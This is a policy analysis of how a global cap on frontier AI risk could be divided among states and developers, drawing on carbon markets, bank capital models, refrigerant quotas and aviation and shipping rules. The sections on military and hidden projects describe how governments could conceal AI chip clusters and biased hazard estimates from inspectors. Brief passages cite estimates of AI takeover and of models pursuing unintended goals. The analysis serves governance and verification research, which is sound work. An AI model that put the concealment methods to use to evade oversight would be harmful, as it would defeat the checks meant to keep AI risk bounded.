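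Countries that agree about a danger must still decide how much of it each may create. EU governments agreed that climate change was serious, but most still gave their industries too many emissions allowances. Some of the safeguards that GCSP lists also come from developers, such as the Shanghai AI Lab and the Emirati company G42, and the US testing scheme is nominally voluntary. A government gives up little by keeping models from terrorists, because doing so does not slow down its champion.

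A government may also restrict a developer because it fears the company's growing power. The same administration wanted fewer limits on military use of Anthropic's models and cut off public access to them. Total risk could remain unchanged if a government reduced a firm's quota while expanding its own military projects, which would go uncounted.

Lobbying for AI may be less one-sided than lobbying for carbon allowances was. Anthropic publicly supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, provided that a fair and transparent law governs that power. According to Basu, its chief executive is the industry's best-known advocate of slowing down. A leading company can also benefit from strict rules if they burden its smaller rivals more, so its support for regulation doesn't necessarily mean it would support a small quota for itself.

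### How AI differs from carbon

European governments were most generous to industries that competed abroad and least generous to power stations in the West. Frontier AI firms also face foreign competition, but they differ from carbon-emitting industries in other respects.

| | Carbon in the EU | Frontier AI | Likely effect on quota inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | About 11,400 installations | A handful of developers | Stronger lobbying, but each quota is easier to watch |
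| Where the harm falls | Worldwide, over decades | Worldwide, possibly within days | Weaker, if the government believes in the danger |
| Secrecy | Verified, published emissions | Confidential tests and criteria | Stronger |
| Mobility | Factories move slowly | Customers can switch models quickly | Stronger |
| Government as customer | Of limited importance | Armed forces want the best models | Mostly stronger |

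The number of firms matters partly because it affects who loses when a government favours one of them. In the carbon market, a government could be generous to industry and leave the cuts to drivers and households. A risk budget has no similarly large group to absorb the cuts. If the national share is fixed, a government that gives its champion more quota must take it from another developer, which would object loudly, or from the military. The government would therefore have a strong reason to seek a larger national share first.

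The best argument that governments would treat AI more strictly than carbon is that AI does harm sooner. No minister in 2005 expected to face the consequences of a few million extra tonnes of carbon dioxide. The US government acted within months of Mythos because it could imagine an attack on American banks. But officials may consider loss of control remote, or not believe in it at all, so a government could be strict about cyber risks and generous about the rest of the budget.

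Secrecy would remove a check that worked in Europe, where published emissions figures exposed surplus allowances and gave the European Commission grounds to cut the next national plans. Nolan reports that under the June 2026 executive order, the US may classify the tests that decide which models count as frontier models, and that the director of the National Security Agency makes that decision. Other states would find it hard to tell whether quotas based on classified tests were impartial, and a government might also be able to hide excess risk.

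AI customers can switch to foreign providers more easily than AI developers can relocate. A developer that wanted to leave the US would need chips, data centres and staff elsewhere, and the US government could use export controls to stop it from taking its models. By contrast, DoorDash, a US delivery company, plans to run routine tasks on cheap Chinese models while keeping sensitive work with a US provider, according to Gioino. Governments are therefore likely to hear about lost customers more often than about relocated companies.

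A government may want its AI supplier to have a large quota so that its soldiers and spies get the most capable model. Dependence on a few suppliers also makes it harder to shut one down for breaking a rule. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that this relationship can turn hostile, but the Pentagon was complaining that Anthropic restricted military use too much, not asking for safer models.

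These differences suggest that governments would face more pressure to inflate quotas for AI than they have in the carbon market. The main exception is that AI could cause sudden harm at home, though how much that deters a government depends on what it believes about the risk.

### China and countries without a leading developer

China has several developers near the frontier, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that China can't accept inspections that give outsiders access to model weights and training. But China's frameworks call for tests of extreme risks and rapid reporting of serious incidents. Bresnick sees early signs that Chinese officials are debating whether to keep foreigners from using the country's most advanced models.

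Those facts are compatible with either strict or generous quotas. Limits on foreign access would resemble the US letter to Anthropic, which controlled who used a model more than how much risk its developer created. No public Chinese case comparable to the events of June 2026 shows how Beijing treats a champion whose model it considers dangerous. Any prediction about China therefore rests mainly on its incentives, which are similar to those of the US.

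Most countries have no champion to protect. Many developing countries depend on technology from the US or China and prioritize access to it, according to Wilkinson and colleagues. They might support a tight global risk budget, since they would suffer from a catastrophe but receive few of the profits. Britain and Denmark had a comparable interest when they backed the European Commission against Poland.

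A country without a developer could still inflate its share to sell it or to attract a foreign company. In Europe, Austria and Slovenia gave new plants free allowances because they feared losing investors. A small state might similarly offer unused quota to a developer that has used up its quota at home. It might also be reluctant to challenge a generous American or Chinese quota if its access to that country's models depended on good relations.

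### How strong is the evidence?

Governments will almost certainly resist some binding safety rules on behalf of their own AI companies. France and Germany did so in 2023, and the US preference for voluntary commitments in September 2026 is consistent with this. But these disputes were about whether to have rules at all, so they don't show how a government would behave after accepting a ceiling on risk.

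It is also well established that a government can quickly restrain a champion when it fears foreign misuse. This evidence is direct too, but it comes from one administration and from restrictions that lasted less than three weeks, for reasons that are only partly public. It is uncertain whether favouritism also played a role.

Governments would probably inflate quotas for their own AI champions if they set their own totals. This judgement is based on analogy and theory, because the only large-scale evidence comes from carbon markets. In the first phase of the EU carbon market, protection of industry explained perhaps a third to a half of the surplus allowances, before subtracting any real emission cuts. The effect could plausibly be larger for AI because the stakes are higher and there is more secrecy, but nobody can estimate its size from the carbon figures.

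Governments would probably bargain for larger national shares before a treaty fixed them, as Iceland and Russia did under the Kyoto Protocol. It is much less certain that they would knowingly exceed a share they had accepted. Kyoto's members generally reported their emissions honestly, but their limits were often easy to meet, and emissions were far easier to measure than the risk from AI.

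## Could a government hide excess risk when risk is only estimated?

A government could hide excess risk much more easily than excess emissions. An inspector can calculate a power station's carbon dioxide emissions from records of the fuel it burned and check those records against the supplier's sales. No such records exist for the chance that an AI developer will cause a catastrophe. Someone has to estimate it using judgment, so a state can appear to stay within its quota while exceeding it, perhaps without knowing.

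Suppose regulators assess each of the six developers in States A, B and C at 0.10 points of hazard a year, but each actually creates 0.15. The reported total is 0.6, exactly the ceiling, while the true total is 0.9. Over ten years, the probability of catastrophe is 8.6 percent instead of 5.8 percent. State A appears to stay within its share of 0.30, although its developers create 0.45.

Honest errors would do less damage if they were independent, because overestimates would partly cancel underestimates. If six developers' estimates were each typically off by 0.05, the total would typically be off by about 0.12 (0.05 × √6). If all six are too low by 0.05, the total is too low by 0.30. Developers and regulators who rely on the same tests, or share the same optimism, will tend to err in the same direction. A quota makes underestimates more harmful, because a developer can expand until its estimated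 hazard reaches 0.10. If that estimate is a third too low, the developer creates 50 percent more risk than its quota allows.

### Why estimates of AI risk are so rough

Engineers can estimate the risk of an electricity grid failing by dividing it into parts such as generators and transformers, finding how often each part fails, and combining the results. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that this is hard to do for AI because a neural network doesn't divide into parts with known failure rates, it may fail in ways its designers never considered, and there is little history to learn from. They therefore ask assessors to place each risk in a broad band, such as one spanning a factor of ten, instead of giving an exact probability.

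Broad bands avoid false precision, but they are too coarse to enforce a quota of 0.10. A band from 0.1 to 1 point a year includes both 0.10 and 0.15, and six developers in that band could together create between 0.6 and 6 points of risk a year.

Most developers have not said how much risk they would accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria. No company stated its risk tolerance as a probability combined with a severity, and all scored below 25 percent for defining a tolerance. OpenAI counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars, but did not say what probability of such harm it would accept. Google DeepMind set no acceptance criteria for the risk that a model pursues goals its developers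 did not intend. No company set a measurable standard for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them.

These scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more in private. The criteria also come from the risk framework by Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, and both named researchers helped write the assessment. But the gap matters for a risk budget even if companies make good private estimates, because other states can't check a quota against figures they never see.

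### What banks did when they estimated their own risk

Bank regulation shows what can happen when companies estimate their own risk under a national supervisor. A bank must fund part of its lending with its owners' money, called capital, which absorbs losses. Under Basel II, a set of international rules that Germany introduced in 2007, large banks could use their own models to estimate the chance that each borrower would default within a year. A lower estimate meant a lower capital requirement. Supervisors had to approve each model first, and banks had to validate it every year.

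Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, tested these estimates with loan data for 2008–12 from the 45 German banks that used the new approach. The banks moved their loans to it in stages, as supervisors approved the models. For several years, two banks could therefore lend to the same company and both estimate its chance of default, but only one bank's estimate would affect its capital requirement.

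The banks' estimates of default risk were 22 to 29 percent lower when they affected how much capital the banks had to hold. For a typical borrower, an estimate that much lower reduced the capital required for each €100 of unsecured lending from between €5.85 and €6.09 to €5.19. Actual defaults exceeded the estimates every year. Behn and colleagues calculate that the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, or 76 percent more, if the rules had used actual default rates.

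The recession can't easily explain this gap, because the estimates that did not affect capital were about right or slightly too high over the same years. The banks also charged higher interest on the loans with the lower estimates, which suggests they knew the real risk. They underestimated risk most where doing so saved the most capital. For the loans they rated safest, they reported an average default risk of 0.06 percent, but 0.53 percent defaulted. Banks with little spare capital also gave lower estimates for the same company than better-capitalised banks did.

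The bias was concentrated in loans that banks made after the reform, and did not come from lowering the estimates for existing loans once the new rules applied to them. Behn and colleagues suggest that banks may have left unfavourable but subjective information about borrowers out of models that supervisors had already approved. The models were slightly better than the others at telling risky borrowers from safe ones. An AI regulator could likewise approve a sound method and still receive biased results if the developer chose which tests to run and how hard to search for dangerous abilities.

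If AI developers understated their hazard by the same proportion, a reported 0.10 would mean a true hazard of about 0.13 to 0.14, and a reported world total of 0.6 would mean 0.77 to 0.85. The actual bias could be larger or smaller. It would also be much harder to detect, because there is no record of catastrophes comparable to the yearly record of loan defaults. The chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe is 94 percent at a hazard of 0.6 percentage points a year and 91 percent at 0.9, so a decade without one would provide almost no evidence about which figure was right.

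### Stricter supervision and its side effects

National supervisors had accepted the low estimates, and a later reform made it easier to see their role. In November 2014 the European Central Bank (ECB) took over supervision of the euro area's largest banks, while national authorities kept the smaller ones. The capital rules stayed the same for both groups. *Supranational Supervision* (Haselmann, Singla and Vig, 2022) compared how German banks in the two groups treated loans to the same companies before and after the change.

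The study compared banks' risk weights, which determine how much of a loan counts towards the capital requirement. Under national supervision, the larger banks used risk weights 8.2 percentage points lower than smaller banks for the same company, although they lost more on those loans. After the ECB took over supervision, the larger banks' risk weights rose by about 7 points relative to the smaller banks', and the difference in treatment disappeared.

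National supervisors had not given similar help to banks with heavy losses, so favouritism towards large banks is a better explanation than concern for struggling ones. Among banks of similar size, risk weights also rose more when the ECB's supervisory team included fewer people from the bank's home country. The link with bank size doesn't hold for every measure of risk. Behn and colleagues had found that the larger of their 45 banks underestimated default risk less, but risk weights can also depend on other estimates, such as how much a bank loses when a borrower defaults.

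The central supervisor had less information about the banks. Haselmann and colleagues found that the spread of the large banks' default estimates fell by 6 percent and that their models became worse at identifying which of the safer borrowers would default. The large banks also lent less to risky companies, while smaller banks under national supervision lent more to them.

The ECB later reviewed the internal models of 65 large banks, according to Agence Europe's *ECB review reveals €275 billion increase in risk-weighted assets since 2018*. It found more than 5,000 problems, and the ECB (2021) reported that risk-weighted assets rose by 12 percent, or about €275 billion, for the models it investigated. At a capital requirement of 8 percent, that is about €22 billion of extra capital. Risk-weighted assets rose partly because the ECB imposed limits while banks corrected their models and partly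 because the models changed.

Basel III, the next set of international rules, still lets banks use internal models but restricts their modelling choices and how much capital they can save. These reforms show that supervisors can correct low estimates, but the ECB finished its review 14 years after German banks began using the approach. An AI regulator would have much less time, since developers can replace their AI models within months.

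### A hazard cap when the value of safety research is unknown

Even an unbiased regulator would have to guess how much protection safety research provides. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides its computing power among customers, research that makes AI more capable, and safety research. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces the hazard of every later model. The regulator promises that hazard will never exceed a monthly ceiling and that, to keep a rival from overtaking, no stage of development will arrive more than 12 months late.

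In Gan's main example, the final model would create about 57 times the permitted hazard if safety research had achieved nothing. The research therefore has to halve the hazard about 5.8 times. If the developer devotes all its computing power to this, each halving takes 2.9 months at the assumed productivity, or 17.2 months in total. The regulator has 30 months, counting 18 months of full-speed development and 12 months of permitted delay. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as assumed (17.2 ÷ 30), no plan can meet both the hazard limit and the delay limit.

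The true minimum may be higher, because the developer also needs computing power to build the model. One plan Gan describes works if productivity is at least 69 percent of the assumed level. The developer does only safety research for a year, then follows its original development schedule and puts all its spare computing power into safety. At 69 percent, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent in the full-speed benchmark, but customers receive no service for 30 months. If productivity is between 57 and 69 percent of the assumed level, Gan's results don't show whether any plan could work.

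A government could hide a large excess in the assumption about how well safety research works. Suppose a developer follows a fixed schedule that would just meet the ceiling if the research worked as expected, but the research works only half as well. It halves the hazard 2.9 times instead of 5.8, and the final model creates about 7.5 times the permitted hazard. A regulator who relied on the original assumption would still report that the developer had complied.

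Enforcing the true ceiling would be a serious disadvantage for a government that feared a rival. In Gan's simulation, the ceiling delays development by 12 months if safety research is as productive as assumed, and by 25 months if it is half as productive. An official choosing between two uncertain estimates of productivity would therefore have a strong reason to prefer the higher one.

Other ways of slowing AI require the regulator to observe something more concrete:

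| Rule | What the regulator has to observe |
|---|---|
| Minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research | How the developer classifies its computing power, and the safety research it publishes |
| A pause in which all computing power serves customers | That the developer does not train or improve models |
| A delay before developers use new models for AI research | Which model does the research |
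| A ceiling on hazard | The hazard itself, as outside assessors estimate it |

Gan assumes that assessors measure hazard accurately and that developers obey the rules, so these results describe guarantees that even an ideal regulator could not give. The 75 percent chance of catastrophe comes from the same AI Futures Project example as the 1 percent monthly cap. Gan also cites forecasters who put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25 percent, and surveys in which AI researchers gave median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. These figures cover different events and periods, but they show that a government looking for an assessor whose views suited it would have a wide range to choose from.

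### Counting chips instead of risk

Computing power is much easier to verify than hazard. A few companies control the production of advanced AI chips. Three make the high-bandwidth memory, one makes the most advanced lithography machines, and TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the advanced logic. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could therefore track every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. Even without inspections, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Inside a data centre, inspectors could measure power use and network traffic, or repeat part of a declared training run to check the developer's account.

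Chips are easier to measure than risk, but a chip quota's link to risk would be uncertain because, like Plan A's compute caps, it would ignore differences in safeguards and improvements in training methods. Inspectors could give credit for safety work, but telling safety research from capability research would be harder than telling training from serving customers.

Some limits on computing power could even increase the risk. In Gan's model, each month that a developer operates a dangerous AI system adds to the hazard, and slower development means more of those months. If safety research achieves nothing, requiring minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. The same kind of rule lowers it by 15 to 71 points across ten versions of the model in which safety research helps. A regulator could verify the shares without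 knowing whether to expect the rule to raise or lower the risk.

Chip counts are therefore more useful for checking hazard estimates than for replacing them. If a developer's computing power tripled while its government still reported a hazard of 0.10, other states could ask which safeguards had offset the growth. Interest rates provided a similar check on the German banks, because they reflected a different level of risk from the one the banks reported.

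### Military and hidden projects

Even accurate risk estimates for every company would leave out projects that no firm quota covers. A government could hide the chips for such a project, or acknowledge the site but refuse inspection on national security grounds.

Small sites are hard to find because their cooling looks ordinary. A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that is usually recognisable in satellite images. One with 1,000 can use the same kind of cooling units as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million chips would remain unaccounted for worldwide after further tracing. That total is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, but even a site with 100,000 chips would be difficult to conceal.

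A government can hide excess risk simply by refusing inspection. Other states might know how many chips its army has but not what it trains on them. If State A's three companies actually create 0.15 points each and a military project creates another 0.10, the state's hazard is 0.55 points, but it reports 0.30. Strict supervision of the companies could also push work into the military project, much as risky lending moved to banks that the ECB did not supervise directly.

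Rivals can deter a secret project if they are likely enough to discover it in time. In the two-country pause that Gan models in *Agreements Have a Clock*, monitoring produces m findings a month on average if one country cheats. The chance of at least one finding within w months is

1 − e^(−mw)

where w is the time the other country has to respond. In the main example, a country's payoff is 2.5 if both cooperate, 3.2 if it cheats successfully, and 1.0 if the other country catches it and the race resumes. A 32 percent chance of detection is enough to remove the gain from cheating, because 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. With 12 months to respond, that requires only 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months on average.

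This amount of monitoring makes cheating unprofitable, but a government that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 percent of the time. Reducing that to 10 percent would require 0.19 findings a month, six times as many. Neither country gains enough from the agreement to justify more than 0.056 findings a month.

How much monitoring is needed also depends on how similar the rivals are. If the country that is behind has as much computing power as the leader, it can catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. A verified commitment by both countries to do the same safety research makes cooperation more valuable and cheating less tempting. In the main example, it extends the period in which the pause can hold from about 19 months to 25.5.

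Gan assumes that every finding is true and that the other country can act on it. That is plausible for a hidden data centre, which inspectors can photograph, but less so for a biased risk estimate, because the accused government can reply that its experts disagree. If only half the findings were convincing enough to trigger a response, the countries would need 0.064 findings a month instead of 0.032. That is more than they would be willing to pay for, so the agreement could not hold even at the start.

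## Could a world body give quotas directly to developers?

A world body could give quotas directly to AI developers only if the governments that host them agreed. Those governments would have to make the body's decisions binding in their own law, let its inspectors in and enforce its penalties. The EU gives quotas for some refrigerant gases directly to companies, and their reported sales have stayed within the total. Unlike UN agencies, though, the EU can pass laws that bind companies. UN agencies write the rules for aviation and shipping, but governments decide whether those rules take effect.

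### The case for one set of quotas

In the example with States A, B and C, a world body would divide the ceiling of 0.60 points of hazard a year directly among the six developers. Governments would then have no national totals to inflate, whereas in the first phase of the EU carbon market they did. This is an advantage only over a budget with no fixed total, because a treaty that fixed the national shares would also keep the total at 0.60.

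A single rule would treat rivals alike wherever they are based. A company in State A could not complain, as European companies did over carbon allowances, that a neighbouring government had treated its competitors more generously. Some companies might welcome this. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) point out in *International Governance of Civilian AI* that strict national rules can lead companies to lobby for common international ones, so that their foreign competitors face the same costs.

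Six developers are also few enough for a world body to keep inspectors at each of them all year. A single team would use the same tests and assumptions for everyone, so a hazard of 0.10 would mean the same in each country. When the European Central Bank took over supervising Germany's largest banks, they lost the lenient treatment they had received from national supervisors. But a single team could still be too optimistic about all six developers at once.

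Relocation would also cause less trouble under direct allocation. If a developer moved from State A to State C under two-level allocation, State C would have to split its share of 0.10 between two developers, while State A could give the freed quota to its two remaining developers. Under direct allocation, the developer would keep its quota of 0.10 and the other five quotas would stay the same. Governments also couldn't offer quota to attract foreign developers.

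### What the body would need

A quota from a world body does not by itself legally bind a company, just as the Kyoto Protocol bound only states. States A, B and C would each have to pass a law that made the body's quotas binding on developers and let national courts enforce them. A later government could repeal that law.

The inspectors would need access to the models. Trager and colleagues expect some safety tests to require knowledge of a model's internal workings and of how the developer trained it. A team with that access to all six developers would know more about the latest methods than any one of them, which would make it an obvious target for spies. Governments might refuse to let the inspectors in. The US restricted foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, and most of a world body's inspectors would be foreigners wherever they worked.

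A world body could announce a fine, cut a developer's next quota or order it to stop training. But it would have no police to collect the fine or shut down a data centre, so it would depend on the developer's home state to enforce its decisions. Other states could add pressure by refusing to sell the developer chips or buy its products. If the developer moved to a country that had not joined the treaty, they would have only these measures.

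State-run developers and military projects are harder cases, because the government responsible for enforcing the body's order would also be the one disobeying it.

### Certifying states instead of companies

Trager and colleagues would leave companies to their own governments and have an international organisation check the governments. Their plan covers civilian AI and sets minimum safety standards. It does not divide a risk budget. It would work in five steps:

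1. States set up an International AI Organization, which writes the standards together with national regulators.
2. Each member puts the standards into its own law. In one version, companies need a licence to train a model with more than a set amount of computation, for example 10²⁴ FLOP. Large AI developers and the operators of data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips need licences as well.
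3. The organisation audits each country to see whether it has adopted the rules and is able to enforce them. If so, it certifies the country.
4. Certified countries ban imports of products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They can also refuse to export AI chips and other inputs to those countries.
5. In a stronger version, a country keeps its own certificate only if its law contains these trade restrictions.

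The fifth step is meant to solve a common problem with treaties. Punishing a violator also hurts the state that does it, so each state would rather leave it to the others. Suppose State C loses its certificate and State A wants to keep selling it chips. Under the stronger version, doing so would put State A's own certificate at risk, and therefore its trade with State B. Restricting trade becomes the default, and a state that wants to avoid it has to persuade the others to change the rules.

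The threat works best against small countries. If State A, with half of the developers, lost its certificate, States B and C would have to give up its AI products, which might hurt them more than it hurt State A. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that if a few key markets left, others could follow, weakening or ending the agreement. They also expect import bans on AI to be hard to enforce, since software crosses borders more easily than goods do. They think international trade law would permit the restrictions under its exceptions for safety and national security.

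Their main reason for certifying states is to keep technical secrets from spreading. If an international body examined the most advanced developers, they think knowledge of how to build the models would probably leak through its staff or files. Some countries are believed to have used the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to learn nuclear secrets. With certification, only the national regulator inspects companies, and the international auditors audit the regulator.

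Certification would not prevent all leaks. To set a sensible limit on computation, for instance, the organisation would still need to know roughly how efficient the newest training methods are. Trager and colleagues suggest borrowing the IAEA's precautions for handling national intelligence, such as restricting it to a few staff. They expect leading states to withhold some information anyway.

They also argue that each government could choose its own way of meeting the standards, which would preserve more of its sovereignty. They add that national regulators could act faster than a body that, like the IAEA, had to refer violations to the UN Security Council, where the great powers often disagree.

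### The models in aviation, shipping and finance

Trager and colleagues take their design from organisations that already audit governments. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, checks how well each country supervises its airlines and publishes the results. ICAO can't ground a plane, but the US aviation authority can bar a country's airlines from the United States if it decides that the country falls short of ICAO's standards. China and the EU have related rules. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) audits governments similarly, and ports can detain or turn away ships from countries that fall short.

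The Financial Action Task Force sets rules against money laundering. It reviews each country's laws, judges whether they achieve 11 practical outcomes, and puts countries with weak controls on a "grey" or "black" list. The share of countries that complied with its recommendations rose from 36 percent in 2012 to 76 percent in 2022. Trager and colleagues note that this increase reveals little about the amount of money laundering, which is hard to measure. An AI body would face the same difficulty, because it could count the laws a country had passed more easily than it could measure the remaining risk.

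They also point out that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when ICAO was founded, to 23 in 2019, even though airlines carried many thousand times more passengers. Better aircraft must explain a large part of that. Governments also have strong reasons of their own to supervise their airlines well, because their citizens are often on board when a plane crashes. With AI, much of the harm from lax supervision could fall on other countries.

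Certification would also need a major addition before it could enforce a risk budget, because a minimum standard does not limit the number of developers and so does not cap their total risk. The organisation would have to make the national share part of the standard, and certify State A only while its developers' combined hazard stayed at or below 0.30. This would be a two-level allocation with trade restrictions as the penalty.

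An audit of the regulator might miss biased risk estimates. Someone auditing German bank supervision around 2010 would have found that the banks' risk models were properly approved, even though their estimates were far too low. Auditors of an AI regulator would have to repeat some of its risk estimates, so they would need the access to AI models that certification was supposed to make unnecessary.

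Trager and colleagues would allow their proposed organisation to inspect companies directly at a government's request, with the government imposing any penalties. They expect smaller countries to use this service because it would cost less than building a regulator and because foreigners would trust the results more. They say states could also make such inspections a condition for receiving AI chips, but expect this to be controversial.

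### How the EU gives quotas to gas companies

Since 2015, the EU has given quotas for hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) directly to companies. HFCs are gases used mostly in refrigerators and air conditioners, and some warm the climate several thousand times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. Importers and producers need a quota to sell them in bulk in the EU. The ozone treaty sets limits on HFCs for its members, but within the EU the European Commission calculates each company's quota itself, and no government receives a national share to divide.

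The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022) explains how the scheme worked in its first years. The EU-wide total fell in steps. The Commission based established companies' quotas on their past sales and updated these reference figures every three years. A reserve, at first 11 percent of the total, went to newcomers and to established companies that wanted more. Each applicant received less as more companies applied. A company that exceeded its quota lost twice the excess from later quotas, so one that sold 110 tonnes with a quota of 100 would lose 20 tonnes.

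Some companies exceeded their quotas, but the total stayed under the ceiling every year. The supply of HFCs, measured by their effect on the climate, fell by 47 percent between 2015 and 2019, though bans on certain products also contributed. The Commission thought the quotas worked rather well. It was judging its own scheme, but the companies' reports support its view.

Those reports leave out smuggling, which the Commission could not estimate accurately. Scarcity had made smuggling profitable by raising prices, which for the most strongly warming HFCs peaked in early 2018 at six to thirteen times their 2015 level. The industry report *F-Gas Regulation Revision* cites trade data showing 2018 imports equivalent to 119 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, while companies reported 111.8 million tonnes to the EU. The report puts the gap at more than 7 percent, though its own figures give about 6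 percent.

National governments are responsible for catching smugglers, because they employ the customs officers and set the penalties. Italy and Romania missed a July 2017 deadline for setting theirs, and the European Commission sent them formal notices two years later. Even the EU, which has its own laws and courts, therefore depends on its member states to enforce a company's quota at the border, and a world body would depend on states for much more.

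### Shell companies and other ways around a quota

The scheme originally let any company import less than the equivalent of 100 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year without a quota. ECOS's *Strengthening the F Gas Regulation* (2020), a paper from an environmental group, reports that one Chinese financial consortium set up hundreds of shell companies in Europe, each importing less than the limit. The paper describes the combined imports as significant, but even a thousand such companies could together import less than 100,000 tonnes a year, which is under 0.1 percent of the 2018 imports. If larger amounts came in this way, the companies must have exceeded the limit.

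Shell companies could do more damage in the reserve. Suppose ten companies ask for equal amounts from a reserve of 100 units, so each gets 10. If the owner of one registers ten more companies, there are twenty applicants and each gets 5. That owner now has 55 units, and the nine honest applicants have 45 between them. The total is still 100, but much of it no longer goes to the companies the rule was meant to help.

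The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/573* (2024) tightened the rules. It allows only one company to register at each address and counts all companies with the same ultimate owner as one when the Commission allots quotas. Applicants to the reserve need three years' experience in trading chemicals or servicing equipment such as refrigerators. The regulation also drops the 100-tonne exemption for bulk gas and charges €3 for each tonne of quota, which companies had previously received free.

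An AI regulator would find fake developers easier to spot, since training an advanced model takes a large data centre. Ownership would be harder to settle, because large technology companies own parts of several AI developers. If a rule counted only outright owners, one company could benefit from several quotas.

The gas scheme also exempts some uses, which resemble activity that a risk budget doesn't count. HFCs for military equipment and for making computer chips need no quota, though these uses made up only about 3 percent of all exempt amounts in 2019. Medical inhalers were exempt too, and the amount of HFCs in them rose by about 45 percent after 2015, while the quotas were shrinking. The 2024 regulation brought inhalers under the quotas but kept the military exemption. Military use would probably be a much larger part of AI risk than it is of the refrigerant market.

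Direct allocation did not prevent a stockpile either. Importers of equipment that already contains HFCs need authorisations from quota holders. The trade publication Refindustry reports that unused authorisations in 2024 were more than five times that year's imports of such equipment, even after a 28 percent fall since 2020. Unused risk quota would need an expiry date to prevent a similar stockpile.

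### When airlines asked for a new baseline

No world body allots quotas to companies for anything like AI risk, but the International Civil Aviation Organization has come fairly close with airlines. Its Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation (CORSIA), which governments agreed to in 2016, requires airlines to pay for emission cuts elsewhere when emissions from international flights rise above a baseline. The scheme sets no ceiling, because airlines can emit as much as they like if they buy enough credits. It also works through governments, and each could choose whether to join its first phase, from 2021 to 2023.

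The baseline was supposed to be the average of emissions in 2019 and 2020. Then the pandemic grounded most flights. The airline association IATA (2020) gives emissions in 2019 as 580 million tonnes. If they had halved in 2020, for example, the baseline would have been 435 million. Airlines that emitted 500 million tonnes in a later year would have had to offset 65 million, although they were flying less than before the pandemic. With 2019 alone as the baseline, they would have had to offset nothing.

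On 30 June 2020 ICAO's Council, a governing body of 36 states, replaced the 2020 figure with the 2019 one for the first phase. IATA had asked for the change, according to the Environmental Defense Fund's statement *ICAO Council Bows to Aviation Industry Request*. EU governments had also backed it before the decision, Watson (2020) reported for S&P Global. ICAO (2020) explained that the original formula would have imposed an "inappropriate economic burden" and gone against what states had intended in 2016.

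That defence is reasonable, because nobody had planned for a pandemic and the resolution that set up the scheme allowed adjustments for unforeseen events. But the episode shows that an industry can persuade a world body to relax a common rule, as it might persuade its own government, and that governments may support the request. The change also applied to all participating airlines at once, whereas a national government that favours its own industry loosens the limit for one country.

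### The shipping vote that did not happen

The IMO's net-zero framework would place duties on individual ships. According to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026), ships would have to use fuel with steadily lower emissions per unit of energy between 2028 and 2035. A ship that missed the targets would have to buy "remedial units", and the money would help developing countries clean up their shipping. The rule would be the same for all ships and would not cap their total emissions.

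IMO members approved a draft Net-Zero Framework in April 2025. In October a group led by the US and Saudi Arabia blocked its adoption, and members postponed the decision for a year. The draft was largely unchanged after another round of talks in September 2026, according to Schuler's *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* (2026). Most countries, including the EU, China, Brazil and many small island states, still supported its main design when they met again in London that winter.

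The meeting ended on 4 December 2026, still without a vote, and the special session that was to adopt the framework never reconvened. Gao (2026) reports in *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* that the IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, explained that members were looking for a compromise, and that forcing a decision could make it harder to agree on the detailed rules and checks that have to follow. Talks in April 2027 will deal with a new text instead.

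The new text is weaker. It replaces two sets of targets with a single set that would later split into two, and it leaves the figures undecided. It would also let shipping companies invest in cleaner projects they choose instead of paying into the common fund, an idea from a group that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq. The rules could take effect in 2029 at the earliest, and ships would have to comply from 2030.

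The main opponents of the shipping carbon price were governments that sell oil, rather than shipping companies. MarineLink's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price* (2026) reports that the US instead proposed a voluntary reward scheme, with liquefied natural gas among the eligible fuels. A few powerful states stopped a rule that most members wanted, even though it applied to ships and gave no country a share to fight over. The US would be at least as hard to outvote on AI, because it hosts most of the leading developers.

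### Where the lobbying would go

Lobbying would move to the world body, and governments would do some of it for their companies. Even in the EU's gas scheme, a member state can ask the Commission to exempt a use from the quotas for up to four years. If a shortage of HFCs threatens the EU's plans for heat pumps, the Commission has to allow extra quota, up to 4.4 million tonnes a year in 2025 and 2026.

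Companies would often gain less from lobbying a world body than from lobbying their own governments. An airline that persuades ICAO to relax the baseline helps its competitors as much as itself, so it has good reason to lobby through an association for a looser rule for everyone. If the six AI developers did the same and raised each quota from 0.10 to 0.12, the world total would rise from 0.60 to 0.72 and the probability of catastrophe over ten years from 5.8 to 6.9 percent. If State A alone gave its three developers the same increase, the added hazard would be half as large.

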